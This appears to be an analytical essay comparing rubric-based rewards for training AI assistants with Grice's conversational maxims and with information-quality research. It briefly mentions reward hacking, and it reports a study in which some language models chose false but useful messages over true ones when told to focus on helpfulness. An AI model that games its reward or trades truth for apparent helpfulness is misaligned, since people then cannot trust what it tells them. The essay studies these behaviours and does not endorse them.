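# Do separate criteria for helpful answers capture how cooperative communication works?

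## What is being compared, and what would count as a match?

A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted, for judging answers. Rubrics come from education, where teachers use them to mark students' work. Developers of AI assistants now use them to grade what their models write and, increasingly, to train the models. Scholars had already divided good communication into parts. In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice sorted the norms of cooperative talk under four headings, and in the 1990s researchers on information systems listed what makes information good. It is an open question whether the three kinds of list describe the same thing, and whether helpfulness has parts that someone can check separately and then add up.

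Suppose someone asks an assistant, "Can I take ibuprofen on an empty stomach?" A short rubric for the reply could have the four criteria below. In answer A, the assistant recommends taking the tablet with food or milk but doesn't mention ulcers. In answer B, it says an empty stomach is no problem, which is poor advice, but gets everything else right.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
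| Advises taking it with food or milk | 5 | yes | no |
| Names the main side effect, an irritated stomach | 3 | yes | yes |
| Tells people who have had a stomach ulcer to ask a doctor first | 3 | no | yes |
| Stays under 100 words | 1 | yes | yes |

The yes-or-no verdicts come from a judge, which may be a person but in AI training is usually another language model (some papers call it a "verifier"). The judge reads the question, the answer and one criterion, and decides whether the answer meets it. A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. Multiply each verdict by its weight, add up the results, and divide by the total weight:

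reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here n is the number of criteria, w is a criterion's weight and c is the verdict on it. Answer A gets (5 + 3 + 0 + 1) ÷ 12 = 0.75. Answer B gets (0 + 3 + 3 + 1) ÷ 12, or about 0.58. The division puts every score on a scale from 0 to 1, so a prompt with twenty criteria has the same maximum score as a prompt with seven.

This is the formula that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used to train models at the data company Scale AI. It is still the usual one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls the normalised weighted sum the standard choice, and Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, describe summing or averaging as the default. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, vary the details by letting the judge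 answer "part" for half a point. Some rubrics give faults a negative weight. Gunjal and colleagues instead word such criteria positively in their scoring ("avoids misinformation"), so an answer earns the points by avoiding the fault.

Real rubrics resemble the toy one but are longer and more technical. One question in the medical set from Gunjal and colleagues is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis over the first four hours. Of the seven criteria in its rubric, applying the right dosing formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents (the unit of dose) each have a weight of 5, while a remark on how to read one of the lab values has a weight of 2. A language model wrote these criteria from a reference answer, and did the same for about 20,000 other medical questions, averaging 7.5 criteria each. The same researchers also tried a general rubric with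 the same four criteria for every prompt: the response is correct, covers all the essential parts, is concise, and meets the user's practical needs.

A rubric-based reward is mainly a training score. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same prompt (16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues), the judge scores each one, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored better. This repeats for a few hundred rounds. *Rubricon* (2026) notes that the same score can also rank responses from different models, which is how large tests use it. One such test is HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 dialogues. A bad criterion in a test misranks some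 answers, whereas in training the model learns to satisfy it.

Developers turned to rubrics because the method that worked best elsewhere needs an answer key. In mathematics and coding, a program can compare the result with a known solution, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains. Gunjal and colleagues point out that this amounts to a rubric with a single criterion. No program can make that comparison for the ibuprofen question or a cover letter. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) lists the obstacles on such tasks: there is no ground truth to verify against, human annotation is expensive, and models trained to predict human preferences are prone to reward hacking, where the reward goes up while the answers move away from the quality it was meant to measure. A preference also carries little information. It shows that a person liked one answer better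 than another, but *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that nobody can recover from it which criteria either answer met, whereas the preference can be recovered from verdicts on the individual criteria.

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, add that people can read a rubric and steer it towards the values or safety rules they care about. Early results supported the switch to rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues' best variant outperformed training on a judge's plain 1-to-10 rating by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench. In that variant, though, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave one overall mark, so the gain supports writing criteria down but provides little evidence about judging each criterion separately and adding up the verdicts.

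AI developers have adopted rubrics quickly. *AdvancedIF* (2025) gathered thousands of expert-written rubrics and trained a Llama 4 model on them to write new ones. Shan and Shao find rubric-like criteria in the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, four widely used Chinese models, although the companies only partly document the practice.

### Two older kinds of list

Grice was interested in how people mean more than they say. He started from the cooperative principle, which is that speakers should make the contribution that the "accepted purpose or direction of the talk exchange" requires at that stage (quoted in Davies, 2000). Under it he placed more specific norms, the maxims, and sorted them into Quantity (enough information and no more), Quality (truth and evidence), Relation (relevance) and Manner (clarity). These categories are secondary to the principle, which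 ties every contribution to a purpose that the speakers share.

Researchers studying information quality began with the people who use data. In *Beyond accuracy*, Wang and Strong (1996) used a two-stage survey and a two-phase sorting study to build a hierarchy of quality dimensions. Some of these dimensions describe qualities that data have in their own right, and others describe qualities that depend on the task at hand. The work rests on the idea of "fitness for use", which *The Product approach to data quality and fitness for use* develops from J. M. Juran's principles for the quality of products and services. The idea is that how good information is depends on how someone will use it. For example, last year's bus timetable may suit a historian but be useless to someone waiting for a bus.

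### Three tests of a match

The criteria "correct, complete, concise, useful" look like Grice's account of cooperative communication. Whether AI developers have rediscovered that account depends on what "recovering the structure" of cooperative communication means. It could mean at least three things, each more demanding than the one before.

The lists might match by naming the same things. Each rubric criterion or family of criteria would then need a counterpart among Grice's headings or the dimensions of information quality, with nothing important left over on either side. Pairing them would still take judgment, since "concise" could belong under Quantity, which warns against giving more information than the exchange requires, or under Manner, where Grice put "Be brief". A match in names could also be weak evidence, because everyone who lists the virtues of an explanation draws on the same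 ordinary words.

A match could also mean that the parts relate to one another in the same way. Grice's maxims can conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives the case of a speaker who must either say less than the listener wants or say something without sufficient evidence. In a plain weighted sum, the criteria are related only by their relative weights. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) says such a sum treats the rubric as an unordered checklist, without accounting for how one criterion depends on another. To match in this sense, a rubric and its arithmetic would have to reproduce the conflicts, priorities and dependencies found in conversation, and having criteria with the right names would not be enough.

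Finally, the criteria might play the same role in communication as the maxims. Davies uses the example of someone who asks whether there is another pint of milk and hears, "I'm going to the supermarket in five minutes." The listener assumes the reply is relevant and works out that the milk has run out and that more is coming. The listener is using the maxims to understand the conversation as it happens, whereas a judge with a rubric marks a finished text. To match the maxims in this way, the criteria would have to be ones that readers rely on to make sense of an answer, and that writers expect them to rely on.

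### Three senses of "independent"

The word "independent" complicates the test about relations, because rubric researchers often use it and related terms for different properties, and a rubric can have one without the rest. Chen and colleagues define a rubric partly by its division into "mutually independent units". Gunjal and colleagues want a judge to be able to assess each criterion in isolation. Weng and colleagues favour criteria that are atomic, overlap little and can be judged independently. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calculates what a reward encourages under the idealised assumption that meeting one criterion has no bearing on the chance of meeting another.

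*Statistical independence* means that scores on one criterion do not predict scores on another. If short answers to the ibuprofen question recommend food as often as long answers do, then length and advice are statistically independent. This describes a particular collection of answers, so further training or a different model may change the pattern even if the rubric stays the same.

*Separate checkability* means that a judge can decide a criterion correctly without judging the others or the answer as a whole. For example, a judge can check whether the ibuprofen answer names an irritated stomach just by looking for the phrase. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* cites a criterion that physicians wrote for HealthBench, which says that a referral to a doctor should not be buried in verbose text. To decide that, a judge has to consider the text around the referral too. Rubric writers have a reason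 to avoid such criteria. *Rubricon* recommends leaving out subjective or complex ones that a simple judge cannot grade reliably, which keeps the verdicts dependable but also limits what the rubric can cover.

*Preferential independence* means that how much one criterion is worth relative to another does not depend on how the answer does on the rest. In the ibuprofen rubric, naming the side effect is worth three times as much as staying under 100 words. That seems fair for answer A. In answer B, the main advice is wrong. A reader gains very little from getting wrong advice quickly, but the mention of stomach irritation might still make them stop and think. If so, the relative worth of the two criteria has changed because of a third, and preferential independence fails. The formula cannot reflect this change, because it adds one twelfth to the reward of every answer that stays under the word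 limit, good or bad.

Two criteria can each deserve their own points even when they are strongly correlated. Suppose that out of a hundred answers to the ibuprofen question, 45 both name the side effect and give the ulcer warning, 45 do neither, and 10 do only one. Anyone who knows whether an answer meets one criterion can guess whether it meets the other and be right nine times out of ten. But the two statements help different readers. Someone with a healthy stomach learns from the first what to expect, and someone who once had an ulcer learns from the second to ask before taking ibuprofen. An answer that includes both is therefore better than an answer that includes only one.

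*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives a contrasting case, about the merits of longer hours. One answer explains both benefits and drawbacks. Another is less informative, but its recommendation happens to satisfy three overlapping criteria, and it scores higher because the rubric counts one property three times. Here the extra points are a mistake. The correlation between criteria could be just as high in this case as in the ibuprofen one, so we can't distinguish the two by correlation alone and have to look at what the criteria are about.

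The word limit, by contrast, may be statistically unrelated to the quality of the advice, and a program can check it by counting words, but its value to the reader can still depend on whether the advice is right. The rule against burying a referral could be worth the same number of points in every answer, yet be impossible to check without reading the whole answer.

Each sense therefore needs its own kind of evidence. A table of scores across many answers is enough to measure statistical independence. Testing separate checkability requires comparing the verdicts of a judge who looks at one criterion with those of a careful reader who has considered the whole answer. Testing preferential independence requires asking people to choose between answers that trade one merit against another, and then to choose again after something else in the answers has changed.

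## Do Grice's maxims divide conversation into independent parts?

Grice (1975) observed in *Logic and Conversation* that the remarks in a conversation are usually connected, and that the people talking recognise a common purpose, or at least a direction they both accept. They may settle it at the start, by proposing a question to discuss, or let it develop as they go, and in casual talk it may be very loose. At every stage, though, some remarks would be out of place. The cooperative principle is the expectation that people will make remarks that fit the shared purpose or direction, and the maxims together describe what this usually involves.

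| Category | Maxims |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Give as much information as the current purposes require. Give no more than that. |
| Quality | Try to make the contribution true. Don't say what you believe to be false. Don't say anything without adequate evidence. |
| Relation | Be relevant. |
| Manner | Be clear ("perspicuous"). Avoid obscurity. Avoid ambiguity. Be brief. Be orderly. |

Grice thought of talking as one kind of rational, purposeful behaviour, so he gave each category of maxims a counterpart outside conversation. Someone who is mending a car and needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. Someone who needs sugar for a cake doesn't expect salt. A baker who is mixing the ingredients has no use for a good book, or even for an oven cloth, though the cloth may be useful later. A helper should also make clear what they are contributing and get on with it. The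 screws and the oven cloth show how much the right contribution depends on the task and the stage it has reached.

Grice had reservations about the list from the start. He thought Manner might need more maxims, and he left out other norms that people observe, such as politeness. He wondered whether the second maxim of Quantity was necessary. Extra information may only waste time. It can also raise side issues or make hearers look for a point that isn't there, but the maxim of relevance already rules out information that does this. "Be relevant" raised questions that he found "exceedingly difficult", such as how people can legitimately change the subject. He also noted that some maxims are more urgent than others, since people judge a long-winded speaker more mildly than a liar. Finally, he had written the maxims as if people talked only to exchange information as effectively as possible,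 which he called too narrow because people also talk to influence what others do.

### What hearers do with the maxims

Grice distinguished four ways of failing to fulfil a maxim. One way is to *violate* it, which means breaking it quietly and may mislead the hearer, as a lie does. Another is to *opt out*, which means making it plain that you won't cooperate as the maxim requires, for example by saying "my lips are sealed".

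In a *clash*, two maxims conflict. Grice imagines two people planning a holiday in France. One wants to visit a friend on the way and asks where the friend lives. The other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." That is too vague for planning a route, but a more precise answer would need evidence the speaker doesn't have. The person who asked can conclude that the other doesn't know which town the friend lives in.

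A speaker who *flouts* a maxim fails to fulfil it so blatantly that the hearer is bound to notice. Grice's best-known example is a reference letter for a philosophy job that praises only the candidate's command of English and regular attendance at tutorials. The reader can reason that the writer is willing to cooperate, because they wrote a letter, and could say more, because the candidate was their pupil. The writer must also know that the reader wants to hear about philosophy. So the writer must want to convey something they are reluctant to put on paper, most obviously that the candidate is no good at philosophy.

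That conclusion is an *implicature*, something a speaker conveys without saying it. Grice set three conditions for a conversational implicature. First, hearers can presume that the speaker is following the maxims, or at least the cooperative principle. Second, the speaker's words fit that presumption only if the speaker also believes what is implicated. Third, the speaker expects hearers to be able to work this out. Hearers may grasp the implicature at once, but it must also be possible to reach it by an argument like the one about the letter.

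Hearers also draw implicatures when nobody has broken a maxim. A driver says, "I am out of petrol," and a passer-by replies, "There is a garage round the corner." The reply would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was shut, so the driver infers that it is probably open. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the passer-by can cancel this implicature by adding, "but I don't know whether it is open". The addition doesn't contradict the original reply.

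The maxims set standards for speakers and also shape what hearers expect, so judging each maxim separately can miss what a speaker conveys. Suppose a judge scored the reference letter one maxim at a time. Its two statements are clear and brief, and may well be true, but they give too little information, so the judge would deduct something for Quantity and add up the rest. Yet the selection committee learns the most important thing from that lack of information. To do so, they have to consider together who wrote the letter, what the writer must know and what such letters are for.

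A speaker can cooperate in Grice's sense without being helpful. Davies (2000), in *Grice's Cooperative Principle*, gives a real example from a university party, where a member of the English department asks a newly arrived poet, "What sort of poetry do you write?" The poet answers aggressively, "Name me six poets." The answer is unhelpful, but the hearer easily works out the message that someone who knows nothing about poetry shouldn't ask. Davies argues that Grice cared much more about rationality than about cooperation in the everyday sense. The maxims explain how people make themselves understood, which they can do while being rude and useless. A list of criteria for helpful answers has a different aim, even where it uses the same words as the maxims.

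Davies also draws on Talbot Taylor and Deborah Cameron, who treat the maxims as principles and not rules. Unlike a rule, which a speaker either keeps or breaks, a principle can be followed to varying degrees. A slightly long answer, for example, applies Quantity imperfectly but hardly breaches it. Yes-or-no verdicts therefore suit such principles less well than they suit rules.

### Grice's later doubts

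Grice revisited the maxims in *Studies in the Way of Words*, published in 1989, the year after his death. He wrote that they do not seem to have "the degree of mutual independence" that their layout requires. Schwellenbach (2025) quotes the main passages in *Revising and extending Gricean maxims*.

Grice had two main worries. The first was about Quality. In 1975 he already suspected that the rule against saying what one believes to be false didn't belong on the list of maxims, because the others apply only when a speaker follows it. He kept it because it seemed to generate implicatures in much the same way as the rest. By 1989 he thought that Quality marks the difference between making a contribution and failing to make one. False information, he wrote, "just is not information". His second worry was that relevance, as a source of implicatures, was "dubiously independent" of Quantity.

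These worries concern different senses of independence. If a false statement gives the hearer no information, it hardly matters whether the statement is also brief, relevant and clear. The value of those merits then depends on whether the statement is true, so preferential independence fails, as it did for the word limit in the ibuprofen rubric. Quantity and Relation lack separate checkability, even if they deserve separate credit, because judging whether a contribution is as informative as the exchange requires means knowing what the exchange requires, and that knowledge also settles what is relevant.

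### How many principles are there?

Other theorists tried to shorten the list. Schwellenbach shows that they disagreed about how many principles to keep and about which maxims belong together.

In 1976, Robert Harnish combined Quantity and Quality into one maxim: "Make the strongest relevant claim justifiable by your evidence." This maxim includes relevance as a limit on which claims count. It also removes the clash between Quantity and Quality in the French holiday example, because "Somewhere in the South of France" is the strongest relevant claim that the speaker can justify.

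In 1984, Laurence Horn took Quality for granted and reduced Grice's other maxims to two principles. His Q-Principle covers the first maxim of Quantity, which is about saying enough. His R-Principle combines the maxim against saying too much with Relation and Manner. Two of Schwellenbach's examples show how the principles lead to opposite kinds of inference. If a speaker mentions having two children, hearers conclude that there isn't a third, because the speaker would have said so. But if a speaker says that someone "was able to solve the problem", hearers usually go beyond the words and conclude that she did solve it. Horn later moved the maxims against obscurity and ambiguity from the R-Principle to the Q-Principle, so the boundary between his two groups wasn't fixed.

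Stephen Levinson proposed three principles, one for each maxim of Quantity and one for Manner. He left out Quality and Relation because he wanted to explain the implicatures that hearers draw by default, without a special context, so his principles aren't a complete list of conversational norms. Asa Kasher called the cooperative principle "wrong and needless" and replaced it with a principle of rationality, under which hearers assume, unless they have evidence to the contrary, that a speaker's aims and beliefs justify what the speaker does. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson relied on a single principle of relevance. They treated any expectation of truthfulness as a by-product of the expectation of relevance. This nearly reverses Grice's later view that truth comes first and the other maxims depend on it.

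This disagreement shows that not everyone who studies conversation finds Grice's four categories in it, but it doesn't prove that the maxims overlap, because the theorists were partly explaining different things. The border between relevance and the right amount of information is especially hard to draw. Horn put relevance and the maxim against saying too much under one principle. Levinson thought this was a mistake, because relevance isn't primarily about information. But he described relevance as "a measure of timely helpfulness with respect to interactional goals", and a speaker needs to know the same goals to decide how much to say.

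### Can rewording make the maxims independent?

Schwellenbach defends the separate maxims of truthfulness, relevance, informativeness and clarity, and adds a fifth, social conformity. It covers what is appropriate to a culture, a style of speech and a particular person. For instance, if a guest in a traditional Cologne pub orders Alt, the beer of the rival city Düsseldorf, the waiter may say that the pub doesn't serve it but can offer a stock cube dissolved in water. The waiter means that nobody should order Alt in Cologne, but a guest who doesn't know about the rivalry will miss the point.

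The main evidence for independence is a series of examples in which a speaker disregards one principle and observes others. A mother who spells out "C-H-O-C-O-L-A-T-E" in front of two-year-old twins is deliberately obscure, but she is also truthful, relevant and informative. In another example, Tom says ironically that he wants three children with a woman at the bar, and his friend Mary can tease him by asking why he doesn't want four. Schwellenbach concludes that truthfulness isn't a precondition for the other principles, because the inference from "three" to "not four" still works when the sentence is insincere.

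However, the irony example does not refute Grice's 1989 claim, which was about the contribution as a whole. Tom's sentence is literally false, but he sincerely conveys that he isn't interested. A lie would be a better test because the message itself is false, and it is much harder to see how the right amount of detail in a lie helps the hearer.

Schwellenbach argues that informativeness and relevance only seem to depend on each other because Grice wrote "as is required", which brings relevance into the definition of Quantity. To separate them, Schwellenbach's version asks speakers to be "as informative as possible" and to avoid "information enrichment" (implying more than they state). This version is supposed to generate the same implicatures as Grice's without mentioning what is required.

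In one of Schwellenbach's own examples, two parents are deciding which of their grown-up children, Mike or Carol, should organise a family party. One says that Mike can't, because he has two children and a lot of work. The other replies that Carol also has two children and a demanding job, then adds that in fact she has three. Schwellenbach counts the first part of the reply as relevant but less informative than it could be. But two children are enough to show that Carol is as busy as Mike, so by Grice's wording the speaker had already said what the discussion required. Under the new wording, that part falls short because the speaker could have said more, but a speaker can always say more, for example by giving the children's names and ages.

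So "as informative as possible" needs a limit, and it's hard to find one among the other principles. The rule against enrichment is about implying too much, and the rule against long-windedness only limits how many words are used to convey a message. Schwellenbach defines relevance as a connection with the conversation or the surroundings, so the children's bedtimes count as relevant because they're connected with how busy Carol is. The limit appears only in Schwellenbach's restatement of the cooperative principle, where speakers try to be "sufficiently" truthful, relevant and informative. Information can only be sufficient for some purpose, so the reference to what the exchange requires has moved from the maxim to the cooperative principle.

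Relevance also helps explain how hearers interpret "She was able to solve the problem." They have to choose between enriching the sentence ("she solved it") and limiting it ("she could have, but didn't"). According to Schwellenbach, they choose the first because it seems more relevant when they know nothing else about the situation. If so, relevance determines which of the two inferences about information they draw.

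The examples establish a weaker kind of independence, which is that breaking one maxim doesn't automatically mean breaking another. Many combinations of verdicts are therefore possible, and it is useful to name each maxim separately. But the examples don't show that a judge can decide whether one maxim was broken without considering the others, or that each maxim has a fixed importance. Schwellenbach gives evidence that their importance changes. In a conversation full of irony, hearers stop expecting literal truth, and they notice a sudden change of subject more.

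Speakers can also give truth less priority than usual. The linguist Jenny Thomas described teaching at a university in Russia, where one term began six weeks late because the students had been sent to harvest potatoes. The rector then criticised each teacher for falling short of the teaching plan. Thomas's colleagues solemnly accepted the criticism and promised to do better, but she said politely that she didn't think she was to blame. They were appalled that she had taken a formality seriously. No single set of weights for truth and social conformity would suit both that meeting and a scientific seminar.

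### Maxims from a single goal

Cognitive scientists have turned the idea of a rational speaker into mathematics. The *rational speech act* model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, contains no list of maxims. It starts with an imaginary *literal listener*, who hears an utterance, rules out every state of the world in which it would be false, and otherwise believes what they believed before:

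P_L(w | u) ∝ T(u, w) × P(w)

Here w is a possible state of the world, u is the utterance and P(w) is how likely the listener thought w was before hearing u. T(u, w) is 1 if u is true in w and 0 if it is false. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results have to be scaled to add up to 1.

The speaker knows the true state. They score each utterance by how likely it would make that state seem to the literal listener, minus the cost of saying it, and tend to choose utterances with high scores:

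U(u, w) = log P_L(w | u) − cost(u)

P_S(u | w) ∝ exp(α × U(u, w))

The number α measures how closely the speaker sticks to the best option. According to *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals* (2021), the speaker chooses at random among true utterances when α is 0, and comes to always choose the best one as α grows without limit.

*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) illustrates the model with a game from Frank and Goodman. The speaker has to use a single word to pick out a blue circle from a group that also contains a blue square and a green square. "Green" and "square" are false of the blue circle. A literal listener who heard "blue" would have a one in two chance of identifying it, while one who heard "circle" would be certain to. If α is 1 and there is no penalty for using either word, the speaker says "circle" two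 times out of three and "blue" one time out of three.

A more sophisticated listener who hears "blue" would reason about this speaker's choice of words. A speaker who meant the blue square would have said "blue" half the time, since "square" would have been no better. A speaker who meant the circle would have said "blue" only a third of the time. If all three objects were equally likely beforehand, the chance that the speaker means the square is ½ ÷ (½ + ⅓), or 60%, compared with 50% for the literal listener. The extra 10 percentage points reflect a small implicature that the speaker probably doesn't mean the circle, because there was a better word for it.

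Several of Grice's maxims follow from this single score. The speaker never chooses a false utterance, because it would give the true state a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. This is a form of Quality. More informative utterances score higher, which gives the first maxim of Quantity, and the cost term lowers the score of longer ones, which gives brevity. Apart from setting the cost, the modeller doesn't have to add these as separate rules or weight them.

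Relevance is missing. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, imagine a friend about to step into a busy street. A remark about a passing cloud may tell the friend as much about the world as a remark about an oncoming car. To explain why everyone would mention the car, they gave the listener a decision to make. They scored an utterance by how well the listener could be expected to do after hearing it:

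usefulness(u) = Σ π(a | u) × R(a)

For each action a, π(a | u) is the chance that the listener takes it after hearing u, and R(a) is how good that action really is. The sum runs over all available actions. A speaker who maximises this score might say "Look both ways!" The friend can then also check for cars the speaker can't see.

When Sumers and colleagues simulated such speakers, usefulness conflicted with truth. The simulated listener chose one of three objects whose colours and shapes were worth points, and the speaker could send one message about one feature's value. A speaker concerned only with accurate beliefs always told the truth, and the listener earned 0.54 points on average. A speaker concerned with usefulness earned the listener 1.28 points but told the truth only 36% of the time, mostly because it exaggerated. The exaggerations also left the listener slightly worse prepared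 for other choices, for which it averaged 0.52 points.

In another simulation by Sumers and colleagues, the speaker became more truthful when it considered a larger set of possible choices. Speakers who care only about being useful may therefore still have a reason to tell the truth, because they can't foresee everything the listener will do with the information. Grice made a similar point in 1975 when he compared information to money, which people often give without knowing how the recipient will use it.

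*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) applies the same model to answers to "why?" questions and stresses that the listener's decision problem can be very abstract. For example, someone may ask why a bridge collapsed without facing an immediate practical decision, such as how to build one.

### How much to say depends on who is asking

An invented example shows what this means for the maxims. A museum closes at 5, and last admission is at 4. A caller who could arrive at 4.30 asks about opening hours. The caller may want to see the exhibition or only to collect an order from the shop, which doesn't require admission. The caller's payoff is 10 for a successful trip, −5 for a wasted trip and 0 for staying at home, minus 1 for listening to a second sentence.

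| Answer | Wants to enter at 4.30 | Collecting a shop order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The museum closes at 5" | −5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| "Last admission is at 4" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both sentences | −1 | 9 | 4 |

A caller who wants to see the exhibition and hears only the closing time will set out and find the entrance shut. If they hear only the time of last admission, they will stay at home and lose nothing. The caller with the shop order will go to the shop if they hear the closing time, but will wrongly stay at home if they hear only the time of last admission. Each caller would therefore be best off hearing a single sentence, but which one depends on why they called. If the museum's receptionist thinks both kinds of caller are equally likely, the best answer contains both sentences.

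The best answer also depends on how likely each kind of caller is. If p is the chance that the caller wants to see the exhibition, giving only the closing time is worth 10 − 15p on average, giving only the time of last admission is worth 0, and giving both is worth 9 − 10p. The receptionist should therefore give both when p is between 20% and 90%, only the closing time when p is lower, and only the time of last admission when p is higher.

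All three answers are true, clear and about opening hours, so a judge scoring each of those qualities separately would rate them equally. A judge scoring completeness would prefer the answer with both sentences, and one scoring conciseness would prefer either sentence alone. The choice should depend on how much the extra sentence helps the person asking. Adding the admission time to the closing time improves the result by 4 for someone who wants to see the exhibition and worsens it by 1 for someone collecting an order. Here, the same calculation covers both of Grice's maxims of Quantity, to say enough and not to say too much.

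To make this calculation, the receptionist has to estimate what callers want, how they will react and how bad a wasted trip is. Maxims may be a sensible substitute when nobody can make these estimates. But then they are rules of thumb for reaching a goal, and how well they work depends on the situation.

### Do people and language models speak this way?

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, tested the idea on people with a game. The participant guides a tourist who has to choose one of three mushrooms. Each colour and pattern raises or lowers a mushroom's value. In one version, green is worth 2 points and spots are worth 1. If none of the three mushrooms is green, "Green is +2" is true but useless. "Spots are +2" is false, but it may steer the tourist towards the best mushroom.

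The researchers described a guide's choices with a weighted sum:

U = λ × usefulness + (1 − λ) × truthfulness − cost

Truthfulness is 1 for a true message and −1 for a false one. A λ of 0 would describe someone who cares only about the truth, and a λ of 1 someone who cares only about the tourist's choice. Participants cared about both, and when the two conflicted, they made a graded trade-off rather than always putting one first. Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, an online formalisation of the model, lists the best-fitting values of λ. In the first experiment, where people chose from 30 messages, λ was 0.55 for participants given neutral instructions, 0.35 for those steered towards truth and 0.85 for those steered towards usefulness. In the second, where people judged whether to say a given message or stay silent, the corresponding values were 0.75, 0.15 and 0.90.

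People gave truth some weight of its own, which counts against reducing everything to usefulness for the decision at hand. They may value honesty for its own sake, or they may be protecting the listener's later choices, as in the simulations. A weighted sum described the choices fairly well, which gives some support to adding up separate merits, but the weights changed greatly with the instructions. A judge also couldn't assess a message's usefulness without knowing which mushrooms the tourist was looking at. The messages were very simple, with one feature and one number each, so the game didn't test whether clarity or good organisation can be added in the same way.

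In *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024) tested seven language models on the same game, including GPT-4 and versions of LLaMA 2 and Mixtral. They treated honesty as Grice's Quality and helpfulness as Relation. Their starting point was that people asked for the time often round it to the nearest five minutes, but give the exact time to someone who is setting a watch. Training on human preferences made LLaMA 2 and Mixtral more truthful and more helpful when they could choose any message. Reasoning before answering often shifted models towards helpfulness at the expense of honesty. For one version of Mixtral, λ rose from 0.50 to 0.85, while for GPT-4 it hardly changed.

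In a second experiment, the models had to either send a particular message or stay silent. With neutral instructions, GPT-4 Turbo sent no false messages, however useful they were, but it sent some when told to focus on being helpful. The GPT models favoured honesty more strongly when the choices were about houses or restaurant meals. These models are now several generations old, so the figures are of historical interest. The method is still useful because it tests how models choose between honesty and helpfulness when the two conflict, whereas most tests at the time scored them separately.

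A more recent experiment with language models shows that relevant facts are not always useful. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) studies group decisions in which every member knows the facts that favour a wrong option, while the facts that favour the right one are scattered among individual members. The final decision is based on a limited selection of these facts. Giving priority to relevant facts reduced accuracy, because the misleading facts were relevant too. Even with perfect labels for relevance, accuracy was 23 percentage points lower than under the original selection method with a Qwen model, and 31 points lower with a Llama model. Whether a misleading fact helped or harmed the decision depended on which other facts were selected with it.

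## Which criteria do people use when they judge answers?

Grice and his successors arrived at their principles by thinking about examples of conversation. Other researchers have asked people what they value in information, or looked at which answers people chose and tried to infer why. The resulting lists share many entries, such as accuracy, clarity and relevance, but they don't all describe the same thing. People can rate a quality as important even if it never decides their choice, or choose an answer for a reason they never mention.

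### What users of business data rate as important

When Wang and Strong started work, most lists of the qualities of good data were based on the researchers' own experience, and a few were based on theories about how data go wrong. Wang and Strong instead asked the people who use data. They accepted the drawback that nobody can prove a list made this way correct or complete from first principles.

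The researchers began with 25 people who used data in industry and 112 business students with work experience. Respondents had to name qualities other than four obvious ones (timeliness, accuracy, availability and interpretability), and then saw 32 more to prompt further ideas. This produced 179 attributes. The researchers put 118 of them in a questionnaire and posted it to 1,500 graduates of an MBA programme, who rated the importance of each attribute from 1 (extremely important) to 9 (not important). In the 355 usable replies, accuracy and correctness were rated most important, each averaging about 1.8. But 99 of the 118 attributes averaged between 1 and 5, so respondents thought nearly all of them mattered at least somewhat.

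To shorten the list, Wang and Strong used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items when people's ratings of them rise and fall together. For instance, respondents who cared more about data being "readable" also tended to care more about it being "clear" and "easily understood", so these three attributes became one dimension, ease of understanding. The analysis produced twenty dimensions, fourteen of which stayed the same when the researchers repeated it with different numbers of groups.

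Twenty dimensions were still too many for practical use, and Wang and Strong already had four broader categories in mind. They wrote each dimension on a card and asked 18 people to sort the cards into three to five piles. Wang and Strong had grouped completeness with accuracy, but only four people did the same and 12 put it with relevance, so they moved it. They also dropped five dimensions that people sorted inconsistently and hadn't rated very highly: traceability, variety of data sources, ease of operation, flexibility and cost-effectiveness. Then 12 other people sorted the remaining 15 cards under four descriptions the researchers had written, and 81% of the cards ended up where expected.

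| Group | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Intrinsic | accuracy, objectivity, believability, reputation |
| Contextual | added value, relevance, timeliness, completeness, appropriate amount of data |
| Representational | interpretability, ease of understanding, consistent representation, concise representation |
| Accessibility | accessibility, access security |

People use a much broader set of criteria than accuracy. Wang and Strong describe managers at an investment firm who thought their data were perfect because the figures were accurate. The people who used the figures disagreed. They wanted to know where the data came from, received some too late, and couldn't always tell whether an amount was in dollars or yen, or in thousands or millions.

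The factor analysis behind the fifteen dimensions grouped ratings of *importance*, so it shows which qualities the same people tend to care about. Nobody in the study measured how accurate, timely or complete any actual data were, and the dimensions may not be separate in practice. For example, if a company needs a week to check its sales figures, its most accurate figures will always be its oldest. Accuracy and timeliness will then be closely linked in the data, even if managers who care about one are no more likely than others to care about the other. Conversely, Wang and Strong note that attributes with nothing in common could end up in the same dimension because people find them equally important, although they thought this unlikely with 355 respondents from varied backgrounds.

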